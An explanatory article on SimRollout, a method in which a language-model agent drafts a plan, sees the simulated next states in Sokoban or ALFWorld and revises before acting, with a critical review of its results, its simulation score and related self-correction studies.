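# Revising a language model's planned action after showing it the next state

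## Agents, next states and the sources of corrective feedback

A language model only produces text, but a program around it, called a harness, can treat some of that text as commands. If the harness runs each command in an environment (a game, a website, a simulated house), gives the model the result and asks for another command, the model is working as an agent. Agents make mistakes, and many of them become obvious only after the command has run. One remedy is to have the model draft an action, then show it the state that action would lead to, so that it can revise the action before it runs. How well this works depends a good deal on whether an exact copy of the environment computes the next state or a model guesses it.

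### The agent loop

*Dyna-Mind* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's loop in standard reinforcement learning notation. The agent reads a state s and chooses an action a, and the environment returns the next state s' = T(s, a), where the transition function T represents the environment's rules. The loop repeats until the agent finishes the task or runs out of steps. The agent receives a reward R only at the end, based on whether it succeeded. Its success rate is the share of tasks it completes within the step limit.

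One of Yu and colleagues' household tasks is "put some book on sidetable". The agent gets a short text description of a room with a bed, a dining table, four drawers, a garbage can and two side tables, along with a list of available actions. Suppose the book is on the dining table and the agent tries drawer 1. It walks over and reads that the drawer is closed, then opens it and reads that it is empty. Each reply is an s', and each took one step to get. The replies are observations rather than full states, which would include the contents of every closed drawer. Yu and colleagues use s for whatever the agent reads, which is fine as long as the reader remembers that s can be incomplete.

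The usual baseline is an agent prompted with the method from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which lets the model write thoughts as well as actions. A thought, such as that books tend to lie on tables, changes nothing in the environment and brings back no observation. It stays in the prompt, where it can help the model choose its next action. A few worked examples at the top of the prompt show the model the format. With Google's PaLM-540B, the best of six ReAct prompts solved 71% of 134 household games, against 45% for the best of six prompts without thoughts, but the average ReAct prompt solved only 57% and the worst 48%.

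That spread is a reason to be careful with the baseline. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance in these same household games to how closely the worked examples resemble the test task, rather than to the interleaving of thoughts with actions. Trivial changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, disrupted that performance. Beating ReAct is therefore weak evidence for a method unless both agents had the same examples. A ReAct agent also already reads every next state s', but only after committing to the action, so a method that shows s' beforehand mostly changes the timing.

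### What the model learns between draft and final action

Suppose the agent in the house has drafted "open drawer 1". To get a revision, the harness calls the model again with the draft in the prompt, then runs the action the model returns. The information the model gains between the two calls can vary a great deal.

The model may have learned nothing new before it revises its answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a model's attempt to fix its answer without outside feedback. In the house, the model rereads the same list of furniture. It might notice that it overlooked the dining table, but the second prompt gives no information about what is in the drawer.

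Rereading can still help when the prompt contains everything needed to check the draft. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested it on SAT problems, a type of logic problem whose answers are easier to check than to find. Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 92.7% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of demanding reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

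The model may instead have seen a next state predicted by a world model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model for text environments as a function, ŝ' = M(s, a), that takes a state s and a candidate action a and returns a description of the state that would follow. The hat marks this state as a guess, since the action never runs. M can be a prompted language model, a model trained on recorded transitions, or a program written by a language model. In the house, M might wrongly predict a book in drawer 1 because drawers sometimes hold books, and the agent would then keep a bad draft because the prediction seems to support it.

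This method is closer to intrinsic self-correction than the terms suggest. If M is the same model that wrote the draft, given only a new prompt, it adds no outside information. The prompt only makes the model spell out a consequence it might otherwise have skipped. A trained predictor adds what it learned from recorded transitions, and a program adds explicit rules.

The harness obtains an observed next state by running the draft in an exact simulator, a resettable copy of the environment that follows the same rules. This gives the real s' rather than a guess. The harness then performs a rollback, restoring the earlier state so that the agent can still act differently. SimRollout, a procedure from Yu and colleagues, does this with a short plan instead of a single action. In the house example, the model learns that drawer 1 is empty before using a step on it. This method requires access to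 such a copy and enough resources to run it. Text games run fast, but a single episode on the virtual Android phone that Yu and colleagues also used took 15 to 20 minutes on average.

Revision of any of these kinds comes before the real action. A ReAct agent gets its correction afterwards, for example when it has opened a drawer and found it empty. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the correction comes later still, after the agent has played a whole episode and failed. The agent then writes itself a note about what went wrong and starts again from a reset environment with the note in its prompt. Late feedback is tolerable when a mistake wastes only a few steps or the agent can try again, but it is of little use to an agent that gets one attempt and has just done something it cannot undo.

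### Sokoban and ALFWorld

Two games supply much of the evidence, and they differ in exactly the respects that matter here.

Sokoban is a Japanese puzzle game from the early 1980s in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked squares. Language models receive the board as text. The version in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) uses a 6×6 grid and lists the positions of the player, boxes, targets and walls by row and column. The player moves up, down, left or right, and walking into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the game as fully observable, meaning the board hides nothing, and deterministic, meaning the same move in the same position always has the same result. The general form of the game is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists believe no efficient method can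 solve it, but the levels in language-model experiments are small, and Yu and colleagues used a single box.

Sokoban is difficult because the player can push boxes but not pull them. *PACE* (2026) points out that a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level is lost, whereas in sliding-tile puzzles the player can undo a mistake. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) also counts as a trap any push that leaves a box against a wall where it can no longer reach a target.

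A level from Yu and colleagues shows that an irreversible push can look unremarkable. The player stands in row 2, with the box directly below in row 3 and the bottom wall in row 5. Moving down pushes the box into row 4. It can't leave that row, because the player would have to stand where the wall is to push it back up. The level is still solvable because the target is also in row 4, one square to the right, so the player can walk round to the left of the box and push it onto the target. If the target had been in row 2, the same move would have made the level unsolvable without any sign that it had.

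The household example comes from *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), which turned a collection of simulated household chores into text games. The six types of task are putting an object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. The games take place in 120 kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms, and researchers usually test on 134 games set in rooms not used in the training games. A prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten short commands, among them "go to", "take", "open" and "heat". When a command fails, the game returns only "Nothing happens", with no reason.

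An agent can recover from most mistakes in ALFWorld. It can close a drawer again or put a mug back, and it loses only steps. But it sees only part of the room, and a single game can have more than 50 places to search.

An exact simulator therefore helps differently in each game. In Sokoban, the model could work out the next state from the board and the rules, so any benefit is help with calculation. In ALFWorld, the simulator can open a drawer and show what is inside, which the model could not work out by reasoning. Part of any gain there may simply come from seeing hidden information before acting. The baselines are consistent with this. Yu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, solved 96.6% of Sokoban levels but 62.5% of ALFWorld tasks with ReAct prompting. They attributed the gap to R1's ability to simulate Sokoban boards correctly in its reasoning, which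 did not carry over to the layout of a house.

### A next state is not a verdict

After the push in the Sokoban level above, the simulator returns the box's new position in row 4, but not the fact that the box can never leave that row, or whether this matters. The next state shows what happens, but whether the outcome is good has to come from a reward, a verifier (a checker that marks an answer right or wrong) or the model's own judgement. Rewards often don't help at the moment of decision. When Yu and colleagues trained agents, every step before the last received a reward of −0.1, even if it made the level unsolvable. Only at the end did the agent receive 10 points for success or none for failure.

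For reasoning problems, Huang and colleagues measured the effect of feedback that indicates only whether an answer is correct. GPT-3.5 initially solved 75.9% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the harness used the correct answers to decide whether the model should try again, the figure rose to 84.3%. When the model had to decide for itself, its score after two rounds of revision was 74.7%, slightly below the original. With the correct answers, the harness could leave right answers alone and have the model retry only the wrong ones. Showing a model the next state allows this selective revision only if the model can tell a good state from a bad one.

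### A short history, 2023 to 2026

Interest in self-correction grew quickly from March 2023 with *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which a single model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. *Self-Refine* tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and reported an average improvement of about 20 percentage points. The gains were largest on tasks where quality is a matter of preference. In mathematics, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's critique of its own mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

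Reflexion appeared in the same month and applied the idea to agents. Shinn and colleagues ran a GPT-3 agent on the 134 ALFWorld games. Whenever it had repeated an action too often or used more than 30 steps, it wrote a note to itself and restarted the game. It solved 130 games in total over a dozen trials, which is not comparable with ReAct's 71% from single attempts. A fairer comparison is with an agent that also restarted but wrote no notes, which stopped improving after six or seven trials.

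*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, May 2023) had models check their drafts with a search engine or by running code, and also tested the same procedure without the tools. On open trivia questions, ChatGPT's F1 score (a measure of overlap with the reference answer) rose from 64.3 to 74.9 with search, but only to 67.3 when the model had to supply its own evidence. This strongly suggests that most of the gain came from the information the search returned. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, however, ChatGPT improved from 72.5% to 78.2% with a code interpreter and to 77.0% without one, so most of that gain did not require a tool.

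In October 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that two rounds of revision without outside feedback lowered GSM8K accuracy from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4, from 91.5% to 90.0% for GPT-4-Turbo and from 62.0% to 36.5% for Llama-2-70B. They also found that Reflexion's earlier gains on reasoning questions had relied on the answer key to decide when to stop revising. One of Self-Refine's largest gains, on writing a sentence around a long list of given words, came from a weak first prompt. When the first prompt included complete instructions, the first draft scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, concluded that self-correction works well where reliable external feedback is available, and found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model had succeeded on general tasks.

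Huang and colleagues' claim that language models cannot yet self-correct their reasoning is now only partly true. In Stav and colleagues' SAT experiments, newer models corrected themselves quite well when a draft was easy to check. But Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* and found that revision without new evidence still lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. Revision also raised the GSM8K accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, from 17.4% to 43.0%.

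## The draft, simulate and revise procedure, and what it gained

Yu and colleagues designed SimRollout, a procedure for rehearsing a plan before acting, as one component of a training method, but they also tested it by itself on three models as their developers had released them. That test shows how much true next states help an agent that is guided only by a prompt. The work dates from October 2025 and was published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

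### One step of SimRollout

The harness repeats six operations at every step of a task:

1. It sends the model the current state and the available actions. The model writes out its reasoning, then a plan of one or more actions, then the single action it wants to take now.
2. It extracts the plan, which the model has put between tags so that a program can find it. This plan is the draft.
3. It runs the plan's actions in order and records the state after each one.
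4. It performs a rollback to the state in which the step began.
5. It calls the same model again with the current state, the first response and the recorded states, and asks for a refined response in the same format.
6. It runs the action from the refined response. The task moves on by one step and the model drafts again.

The draft is a list of actions â₁, â₂, …, âₙ. The harness computes s'₁ = T(s, â₁), then s'₂ = T(s'₁, â₂), and so on to s'ₙ. The real step is T(s, a*), where a* is the action from the refined response. It starts from the same state s as the simulation. Yu and colleagues don't give the rollback after the simulation a separate line in their pseudocode, but they tell the model in the prompt for the second call that the environment is back at the current step.

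The simulator checks only the draft, so if the model replaces a bad draft with a worse action, the harness still runs it. A second simulation would catch some of these cases but would require a third model call, and SimRollout allows only one round per step.

The step counter also rises by one per loop, however long the plan was. An agent that drafts three actions at a time can therefore see three future states per step, while a ReAct agent sees one. This hardly matters in Sokoban, where the whole board is visible. But an agent in ALFWorld can run out of steps while it is still opening drawers, so drafting lets it do a good deal of searching that doesn't count toward the step limit.

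### What the second prompt asks

The prompt for the second call includes the model's draft as an "example response", without identifying it as the model's own, followed by the "ground truth feedback". Leaving that out may make the draft easier to reject, though Yu and colleagues did not compare different wordings.

The model must then consider correctness, meaning whether the outcomes described in the draft match what happened and whether any of the actions were wrong or had no effect. It must also consider progress, meaning whether the recorded states are any closer to the goal. The prompt also includes a warning that the example may contain imagined outcomes and an instruction not to repeat them.

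The accuracy of a model's prediction doesn't determine whether its action is useful. Suppose the task is to put a book on a side table. The model might draft "open drawer 1" and correctly predict that the drawer will be empty. It should then look elsewhere, because opening an empty drawer won't help. Or it might draft "go to diningtable 1" and predict a laptop there, but the simulator shows a book. The model should then correct its prediction and keep the action, because the action leads to the book. Since a changed response doesn't always mean a changed action, anyone counting revisions has to compare the actions themselves.

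If the draft was correct and made progress, the model is instructed to "directly output the example response verbatim". This is meant to protect good drafts, because revision can otherwise lower scores, as it did in Huang and colleagues' experiments. A model asked to "refine" something tends to treat it as needing refinement, and the verbatim instruction explicitly allows it to change nothing.

It is a weak safeguard, though, because the model that wrote the draft also decides whether the draft was good, with no outside check on that decision. Yu and colleagues report only final success rates, so their results do not show how often revision corrected an error, how often it introduced one, or how often each model returned its draft unchanged.

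When the draft does need changing, Yu and colleagues prompt the model to include the relevant details of the feedback but write the response as a standalone answer that doesn't mention any feedback. They do this because they later train the model on the refined responses as though it had written them without help, in a method called Dyna-GRPO. The verbatim rule probably exists for the same reason. An agent that isn't in training wouldn't need to hide the feedback, and it could keep a draft by replying with one word, such as "keep", which would use far fewer tokens.

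### What each step costs

SimRollout doubles the number of model calls, so a task that takes 20 steps needs 40 calls. The second call takes more compute than the first because its prompt contains the state, the whole draft and up to n further states, and the model writes a full response even when it changes nothing.

The simulator has to run n + 1 actions per step, n for the rehearsal and one for real, which is trivial for text games. Rolling back the environment after the rehearsal is harder. The harness can reload a saved copy of the environment, or it can restart the task and replay every action so far, but replaying works only if the same actions always lead to the same state. An agent that sends emails or places orders on a live website can't use either method unless someone has built a copy of that website for it to practise on.

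### A Sokoban level, move by move

The Sokoban level described earlier, with the player directly above the box, illustrates the procedure. Positions are written (row, column), counting from zero at the top left. The player starts at (2,2), the box is at (3,2) and the target is at (4,3). Walls stand at (2,3) and (3,3) and along row 5, while (2,1), (3,1), (4,1) and (4,2) are free. The level comes from Yu and colleagues, but the wall at (3,3) and the faulty draft are additions for illustration.

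The target is one row down and one column to the right of the box, so the box needs one push down and one push right. Suppose the model fails to account for the wall at (3,3) and drafts "left, down, right", which pushes the box right first. The first two moves go round to the left of the box, and the third pushes it.

| Draft move | Player, as expected | Box, as expected | Player, in simulator | Box, in simulator |
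|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (2,2) | (3,2) | (2,2) | (3,2) |
| left | (2,1) | (3,2) | (2,1) | (3,2) |
| down | (3,1) | (3,2) | (3,1) | (3,2) |
| right | (3,2) | (3,3) | (3,1) | (3,2) |

The first two moves go as expected. On the third, the wall blocks the box, the box blocks the player, and nothing moves. The simulator returns the same board twice in a row with no explanation, so the model has to infer from the repetition that the push failed because of the wall.

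It then has to find a better plan, and the simulator doesn't help with that either. The draft had a second flaw, at a step the rehearsal didn't reach. Even with the box at (3,3), the player would have had to stand at (2,3) to push it down onto the target, and (2,3) is a wall. Pushing down first avoids both problems. The revised plan is "down, left, down, right", which Yu and colleagues' trained model also produced for their version of the level.

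| Revised move | Player | Box |
|---|---|---|
| start | (2,2) | (3,2) |
| down | (3,2) | (4,2) |
| left | (3,1) | (4,2) |
| down | (4,1) | (4,2) |
| right | (4,2) | (4,3), on the target |

The first action has changed from "left" to "down". The harness runs only that part of the revised plan now, moving the player to (3,2) and the box to (4,2).

At the next step the model drafts again, and the best plan is now "left, down, right", the same plan that just failed. This time the player moves to (3,1), (4,1) and then (4,2), and the box ends on the target at (4,3). The prediction is correct and the plan solves the level, so the model should return its draft unchanged. If it does so from here on, the level takes four real moves, eight model calls and nine rehearsed moves.

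The example also shows why SimRollout simulates a plan instead of a single action. Given only the first action, the simulator would have returned a board with the player at (2,1) and the box unmoved. Nothing is wrong with that state, because the mistake only becomes visible two moves later.

In this case the revision only saves moves. A player who carried out the faulty draft would be at (3,1) with the level still solvable, and could walk back up and to the right, start again, and finish in nine moves instead of four. Since the success rate counts any solution within the step limit, this saving may not affect it. Revisions improve the score when they prevent a push that would make the level unsolvable or keep an agent from running out of steps.

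### Results for three models

Yu and colleagues compared SimRollout with ReAct prompting on three models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024 with seven billion parameters; the November 2024 version of GPT-4o; and GPT-4.1, from April 2025. All three are at least a year and a half older than the models in use in December 2026, and none is a reasoning model that works through a long chain of thought before answering. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published success rates.

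| Model | Game | ReAct | SimRollout | Gain in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sokoban | 25.8 ± 1.8% | 30.0 ± 1.4% | 4.2 | 6% |
| GPT-4o | Sokoban | 37.8 ± 1.0% | 41.4 ± 1.2% | 3.6 | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Sokoban | 67.9 ± 1.0% | 71.1 ± 1.3% | 3.2 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 35.4 ± 1.9% | 39.1 ± 1.6% | 3.7 | 6% |
| GPT-4o | ALFWorld | 51.3 ± 2.1% | 64.8 ± 2.5% | 13.5 | 28% |
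| GPT-4.1 | ALFWorld | 54.4 ± 2.1% | 67.9 ± 2.0% | 13.5 | 30% |

Every model did better on both games with SimRollout. The Sokoban gains are modest for a procedure that shows the model exactly what its plan will do. GPT-4o still failed on 59% of levels with a single box. ReSim, a procedure from the same paper that uses more computation to try out many plans and rank them, solved 96.4%, so the simulator was not the limit. Seeing one bad plan fail is evidently only a small help in finding a good one.

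### Do stronger models gain more?

Yu and colleagues conclude from these figures that stronger models improve more than weaker ones. They suggest that models like Qwen2.5-7B lack the reasoning ability needed to correct their own mistakes.

In percentage points, the stronger models gained more only on ALFWorld, where GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each gained 13.5 points and Qwen2.5-7B gained 3.7. On Sokoban, the weakest model gained the most and the strongest gained the least.

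Percentage points are arguably the wrong unit, since a model that already solves 68% of levels has fewer failures left to fix. Dividing each gain by the ReAct failure rate gives the share of failures removed. GPT-4.1 failed on 32.1% of Sokoban levels and gained 3.2 points, or 10% of its failures, while the other two models recovered about 6% of theirs. On this measure the claim holds weakly on Sokoban and strongly on ALFWorld. Dividing the gain by the original success rate instead gives 16%, 10% and 5% on Sokoban, which puts the weakest model far ahead again. The Sokoban results therefore give the claim little support, because the ranking depends on the choice of denominator.

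Of the three measures, the share of failures removed is the closest to what a user would want to know, but it is a net figure. If SimRollout made GPT-4.1 lose 2% of the Sokoban levels it would otherwise have won, its score would fall by about 1.4 points, and the procedure would have had to turn about 14% of the failures into wins to end up 3.2 points ahead. The published scores are compatible with many such combinations of gains and losses.

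The ALFWorld pattern is real, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. GPT-4.1 beats GPT-4o by 30 points on Sokoban, but the two have nearly the same starting score on ALFWorld and exactly the same gain. The evidence is therefore a single contrast between a small open-weight model and two large OpenAI models, which differ from it in size, training data and developer. Yu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-32B with ReAct prompting, and it scored 36.2% on ALFWorld, almost the same as the smaller Qwen model. They don't report running SimRollout on Qwen2.5-32B, which would have shown whether size alone makes a difference within one model family.

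The results also don't establish reasoning ability as the explanation, because success rates alone can't distinguish between several possible causes. A weak model may fail to use the feedback, as Yu and colleagues propose. It may also write drafts too short or aimless to reveal anything useful when simulated, or it may find the object sooner and then fail at a later part of the task, such as heating it.

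### How much of this could be noise

Yu and colleagues averaged their main results over three runs. The comparison presumably also uses three runs per cell, because its ReAct scores for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o match those in the main results. The paper does not define the ± figures. They could be standard deviations, which describe the spread of individual runs, or standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of the average and, with three runs, are smaller by a factor of 1.7.

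Whether the ± figures are standard deviations or standard errors matters for the small gains. With three runs on each side, a gain has to be about 2.8 times its standard error to pass the usual 5% test. If the figures are standard deviations, five of the six gains pass, and Qwen2.5-7B's ALFWorld gain falls just short at 2.6 standard errors. If they are standard errors, only the two gains of 13.5 points pass, at 4.1 and 4.7. The Sokoban gains average 3.7 points across the three models, which is more than three standard errors even if the ± figures are standard errors, so it is reasonable to believe that SimRollout helped on Sokoban by a few points. The differences between the models there, of at most one point, are not meaningful.

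Studies of other agents suggest similar caution. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks. Single-run scores for the same agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when the sampling temperature was set to zero, which should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly. They warn that reported improvements of two or three points may be noise. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their power analysis found that it takes about nine runs to detect a gain of two points and about 36 to detect a gain of one. The number of runs needed scales with the inverse square of the gain, so a gain of 3.5 points would need about three. Three runs is therefore close to the minimum for detecting effects the size of those on Sokoban, and far too few to rank them.

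Repeated runs also miss a source of error, because every run uses the same test problems. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou and Wen (2026) separated this error from the variation between runs for 16 models on 99 programming problems. For the median model, no amount of repetition could have narrowed the confidence interval by more than 14%, since most of the uncertainty came from the limited set of problems. The ALFWorld scores appear to come from the games set in familiar rooms, of which there are 140 in Shridhar and colleagues' release. A gain of 13.5 points there is about 19 games, and a gain of 3.7 points is about five. Playing the same games with both methods cancels part of this uncertainty. A 19-game gain is hard to attribute to chance, but chance could easily explain a gain of five.

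### The simulation score

Yu and colleagues attribute the larger ALFWorld gains to errors in the models' own predictions. To measure these errors, they devised a simulation score between 0 and 1. A language model extracts the agent's final plan and predicted end state from its response. The harness then runs the plan to get the true state, and a judge, Qwen3-235B from 2025, compares the two states and awards points. A game's score is the average over its turns.

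| Model | Sokoban success | Sokoban simulation score | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% | 0.21 | 35.4% | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.0% | 0.54 | 55.2% | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.6% | 0.93 | 62.5% | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to imitate ReSim | 71.9% | 0.62 | 78.9% | 0.37 |
| The same model after Dyna-GRPO | 82.5% | 0.67 | 92.5% | 0.43 |

This explanation seems to fit the available simulation scores, but there are none for GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, the two models whose gains need explaining. A model whose predictions are usually wrong has more to learn from the true state. DeepSeek-R1 scores 0.93 on Sokoban, where a simulator would seldom need to correct its predictions, but only 0.36 on ALFWorld. DeepSeek-V3 shows a smaller gap in the same direction. Qwen2.5-7B, the only model with both a simulation score and a SimRollout result, also fits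 because its scores on the two games are similar and so are its gains.

The score also depends less on correct prediction than its name suggests. Prediction accounts for only 0.3 of the possible 1.0 points. The other 0.7 are for progress, which the judge assesses from the true state, regardless of what the agent imagined. In Sokoban, predicting the player's position correctly earns 0.1, the boxes and targets up to 0.15, and the walls and empty squares 0.05. A plan that solves the level earns 0.7 for progress, and one that makes it unsolvable earns 0.

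Most of the score measures how good the plan is, as the level worked through above shows. The draft "left, down, right" puts the player and the box in the wrong places, so it gets 0.05 for the target, perhaps 0.05 more for the walls, and nothing for progress. A response with the same moves but a correct prediction of the blocked push would score 0.3. A response with the winning plan but a wrong description of every position would score 0.7.

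This undermines one of the paper's main findings, that simulation scores correlate with success, which Li and colleagues repeat in their survey as a sign that a model's reasoning and its internal world model improve together. A score that gives 0.7 points for getting closer to the goal would correlate with reaching it even if the agent's predictions were worthless. The connection can also be weak. In ALFWorld, DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen model trained to imitate ReSim had almost identical simulation scores, 0.36 and 0.37, but their success rates were 16 percentage points apart. After Dyna-GRPO, the Qwen model solved 92.5% of games with a simulation score of only 0.43.

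The scoring rules are partly responsible for the low scores on ALFWorld. An agent that opens a series of empty drawers makes little or no progress on each turn, so it earns only a small part of the 0.7 points even if it predicts every drawer correctly. If a command fails with "Nothing happens", the judge gives no points for correctness either, even if the agent expected the failure. Yu and colleagues list ReSim at 1.00 on both games because its reasoning contains the true states by construction. That figure can't have come from the same scoring rules, because ReSim looks only two actions ahead in ALFWorld, and two actions from the start of a game no book is on any side table. Comparing R1's 0.36 with a perfect 1.00 exaggerates how badly R1 predicts.

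A measure that left out progress would be more informative. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses one for command-line agents. For each turn in which the model explicitly predicts the next state in its reasoning, the prediction counts as correct if it agrees in meaning with what the environment returned. Training raised accuracy on this measure from 69.9% to 78.3%. These percentages don't measure accuracy on ALFWorld, but using the same method on ALFWorld games, with separate scores for predictions about visible and hidden things, would show directly how much a simulator has to correct.

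### Hidden objects as the likelier explanation

A simpler reason to expect more from a simulator in ALFWorld, which does not depend on the score, is that some objects are hidden. Shridhar and colleagues put them in different places in different games, even in the same room. In the book task, Yu and colleagues' trained model imagined that the dining table would hold a credit card, a CD player, a laptop, several pens, a nutshell, a vase and "book 3". The list is plausible, but it is a guess, and the model could not find out what was on the table by reasoning about the room.

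Results from the two DeepSeek models give some support to this. R1 generates nearly six times as many tokens per turn as V3. Its success rate is 40 points higher than V3's on Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, but only 7 points higher on ALFWorld. GPT-4o gained almost twice that on ALFWorld from one extra call per step with the true states in the prompt. The comparison is only suggestive because the models differ, but it fits the idea that ALFWorld agents mostly lack information and Sokoban agents mostly lack calculation.

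If so, "correcting mistakes" is a misleading description of much of what happened on ALFWorld. An agent that drafts "open drawer 1" when the book could be in any of four drawers has made no mistake. The draft becomes pointless only because the rehearsal has already shown that the drawer is empty. Yu and colleagues read their results as evidence that errors in world modelling hold agents back, "especially" in tasks like ALFWorld. But a perfect world model in their sense would have to predict what is inside closed drawers, which can't be inferred from what the agent has seen.

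### The missing second call

SimRollout gives the model two things that ReAct does not, the true next states and a second call in which to think again. A control that separates their effects would make the second call with the same draft and the same questions about correctness and progress, but without the ground truth feedback. Yu and colleagues do not report this control.

It is hard to guess how revising without seeing the true states would affect Sokoban scores. Everything the model needed to reject "left, down, right" was on the board from the start, so a second look might have been enough, and the gain of three or four points is small enough that a second look could explain all of it. But revision without new information can also lower scores. If it would have done so here, the true states helped more than the table suggests, because their benefit also offset that loss.

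On ALFWorld, a second look at the planned action can't show the model what is in a closed drawer. It might still fix a badly chosen command or remind the model of a place it has already searched, so some of the 13.5 points could come from the extra call, though probably not most of them. The more serious alternative explanation is that the SimRollout agent can search in simulation without using real steps. Testing that would take a different control, in which a ReAct agent gets enough additional steps to actually open every drawer that the SimRollout agent opened in simulation.

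## Whether the gain comes from the information or from another attempt

A second call without the true next states is an important control for SimRollout, because a revised action is also a second sample from the model. Sampling usually involves some randomness, so the second action can differ from the first, and is sometimes better, even when the prompt contains nothing new.

### What extra attempts are worth on their own

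Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. If a perfect checker inspects the attempts and keeps a right one whenever there is one, the success rate is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.3, the chance that at least one of k = 5 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 0.83. The success rate rises from 30% to 83% even though the model learns nothing between attempts.

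All of that gain depends on the checker. Without one, the harness cannot identify which of its five answers is right, and if it returns the last one, the success rate is still 30%. SimRollout has a similar limitation because it revises once per step and runs whatever the revision returns. Let p be the probability that the draft is right, c the correction rate and e the error-introduction rate. The revised action is then right with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)c. If the revision is just a fresh sample, c = p and e = 1 − p, which gives p² + (1 − p)p = p, so revising does not change the success rate. A perfect checker would make e zero and leave c at p, which gives the formula above with k = 2, or 51% when p is 0.3. A model that judges its own draft falls between these two cases. The rival explanation for SimRollout's gains is therefore a second attempt combined with the model's existing ability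 to recognise a bad draft.

The formula doesn't transfer to SimRollout for three other reasons. It counts attempts at a whole task, while SimRollout revises single actions, many of which don't decide the outcome. It assumes that attempts are independent, but the revising model can see its own draft. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026), a theoretical analysis of agents that retry with their failures still in the prompt, shows that clearing the prompt first reduces the number of attempts needed. The formula also assumes that every problem has the same p, but a model that always solves 30 problems out of 100 and never solves the rest will still have solved only 30 after five attempts.

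### Early tests on GPT-4

In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from Blocksworld, in which a hand restacks blocks into a required arrangement. GPT-4 solved 40 of them in one attempt. It solved 55 when a second GPT-4 prompt criticised each plan and the model tried again, for up to 15 rounds. With criticism from VAL, a program that checks plans exactly, it solved 88. Valmeekam and colleagues warned that even the rise from 40 to 55 might come from the extra attempts rather than the criticism. GPT-4 was a poor critic, approving 38 of the 45 final plans that were wrong.

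Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested that suspicion directly, again on GPT-4, using three kinds of problem. In Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. The remaining problems come from Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with obscure names for the actions. They are written in STRIPS, a formal planning notation that gives every action preconditions and effects.

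For each task, a sound verifier (a program that never accepts a wrong answer) gave one of three levels of feedback: that the answer was wrong, what the first error was, or what all the errors were. GPT-4 also received its earlier failed answers. In the re-asking condition, it received neither the feedback nor those answers, and the harness repeated the original question until the verifier accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. The self-critique and feedback conditions allowed up to 15 rounds. Each figure is the percentage of 100 problems solved.

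| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Told "wrong" | Told first error | Told all errors | Re-asked, up to 15 | Re-asked, up to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

On graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, asking the model again without feedback did as well as giving it any kind of feedback. On Game of 24, asking again was behind at 15 attempts and ahead at 25, and the extra attempts used few tokens because the prompt did not grow. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. The verifier was essential, because when the harness instead took the most common of 15 answers, GPT-4 scored 6%, 14%, 42% and 4%, practically the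 same as with one attempt. When GPT-4 checked its own graph colourings, it rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions, which explains how self-critique could lower the score from 16% to 2%.

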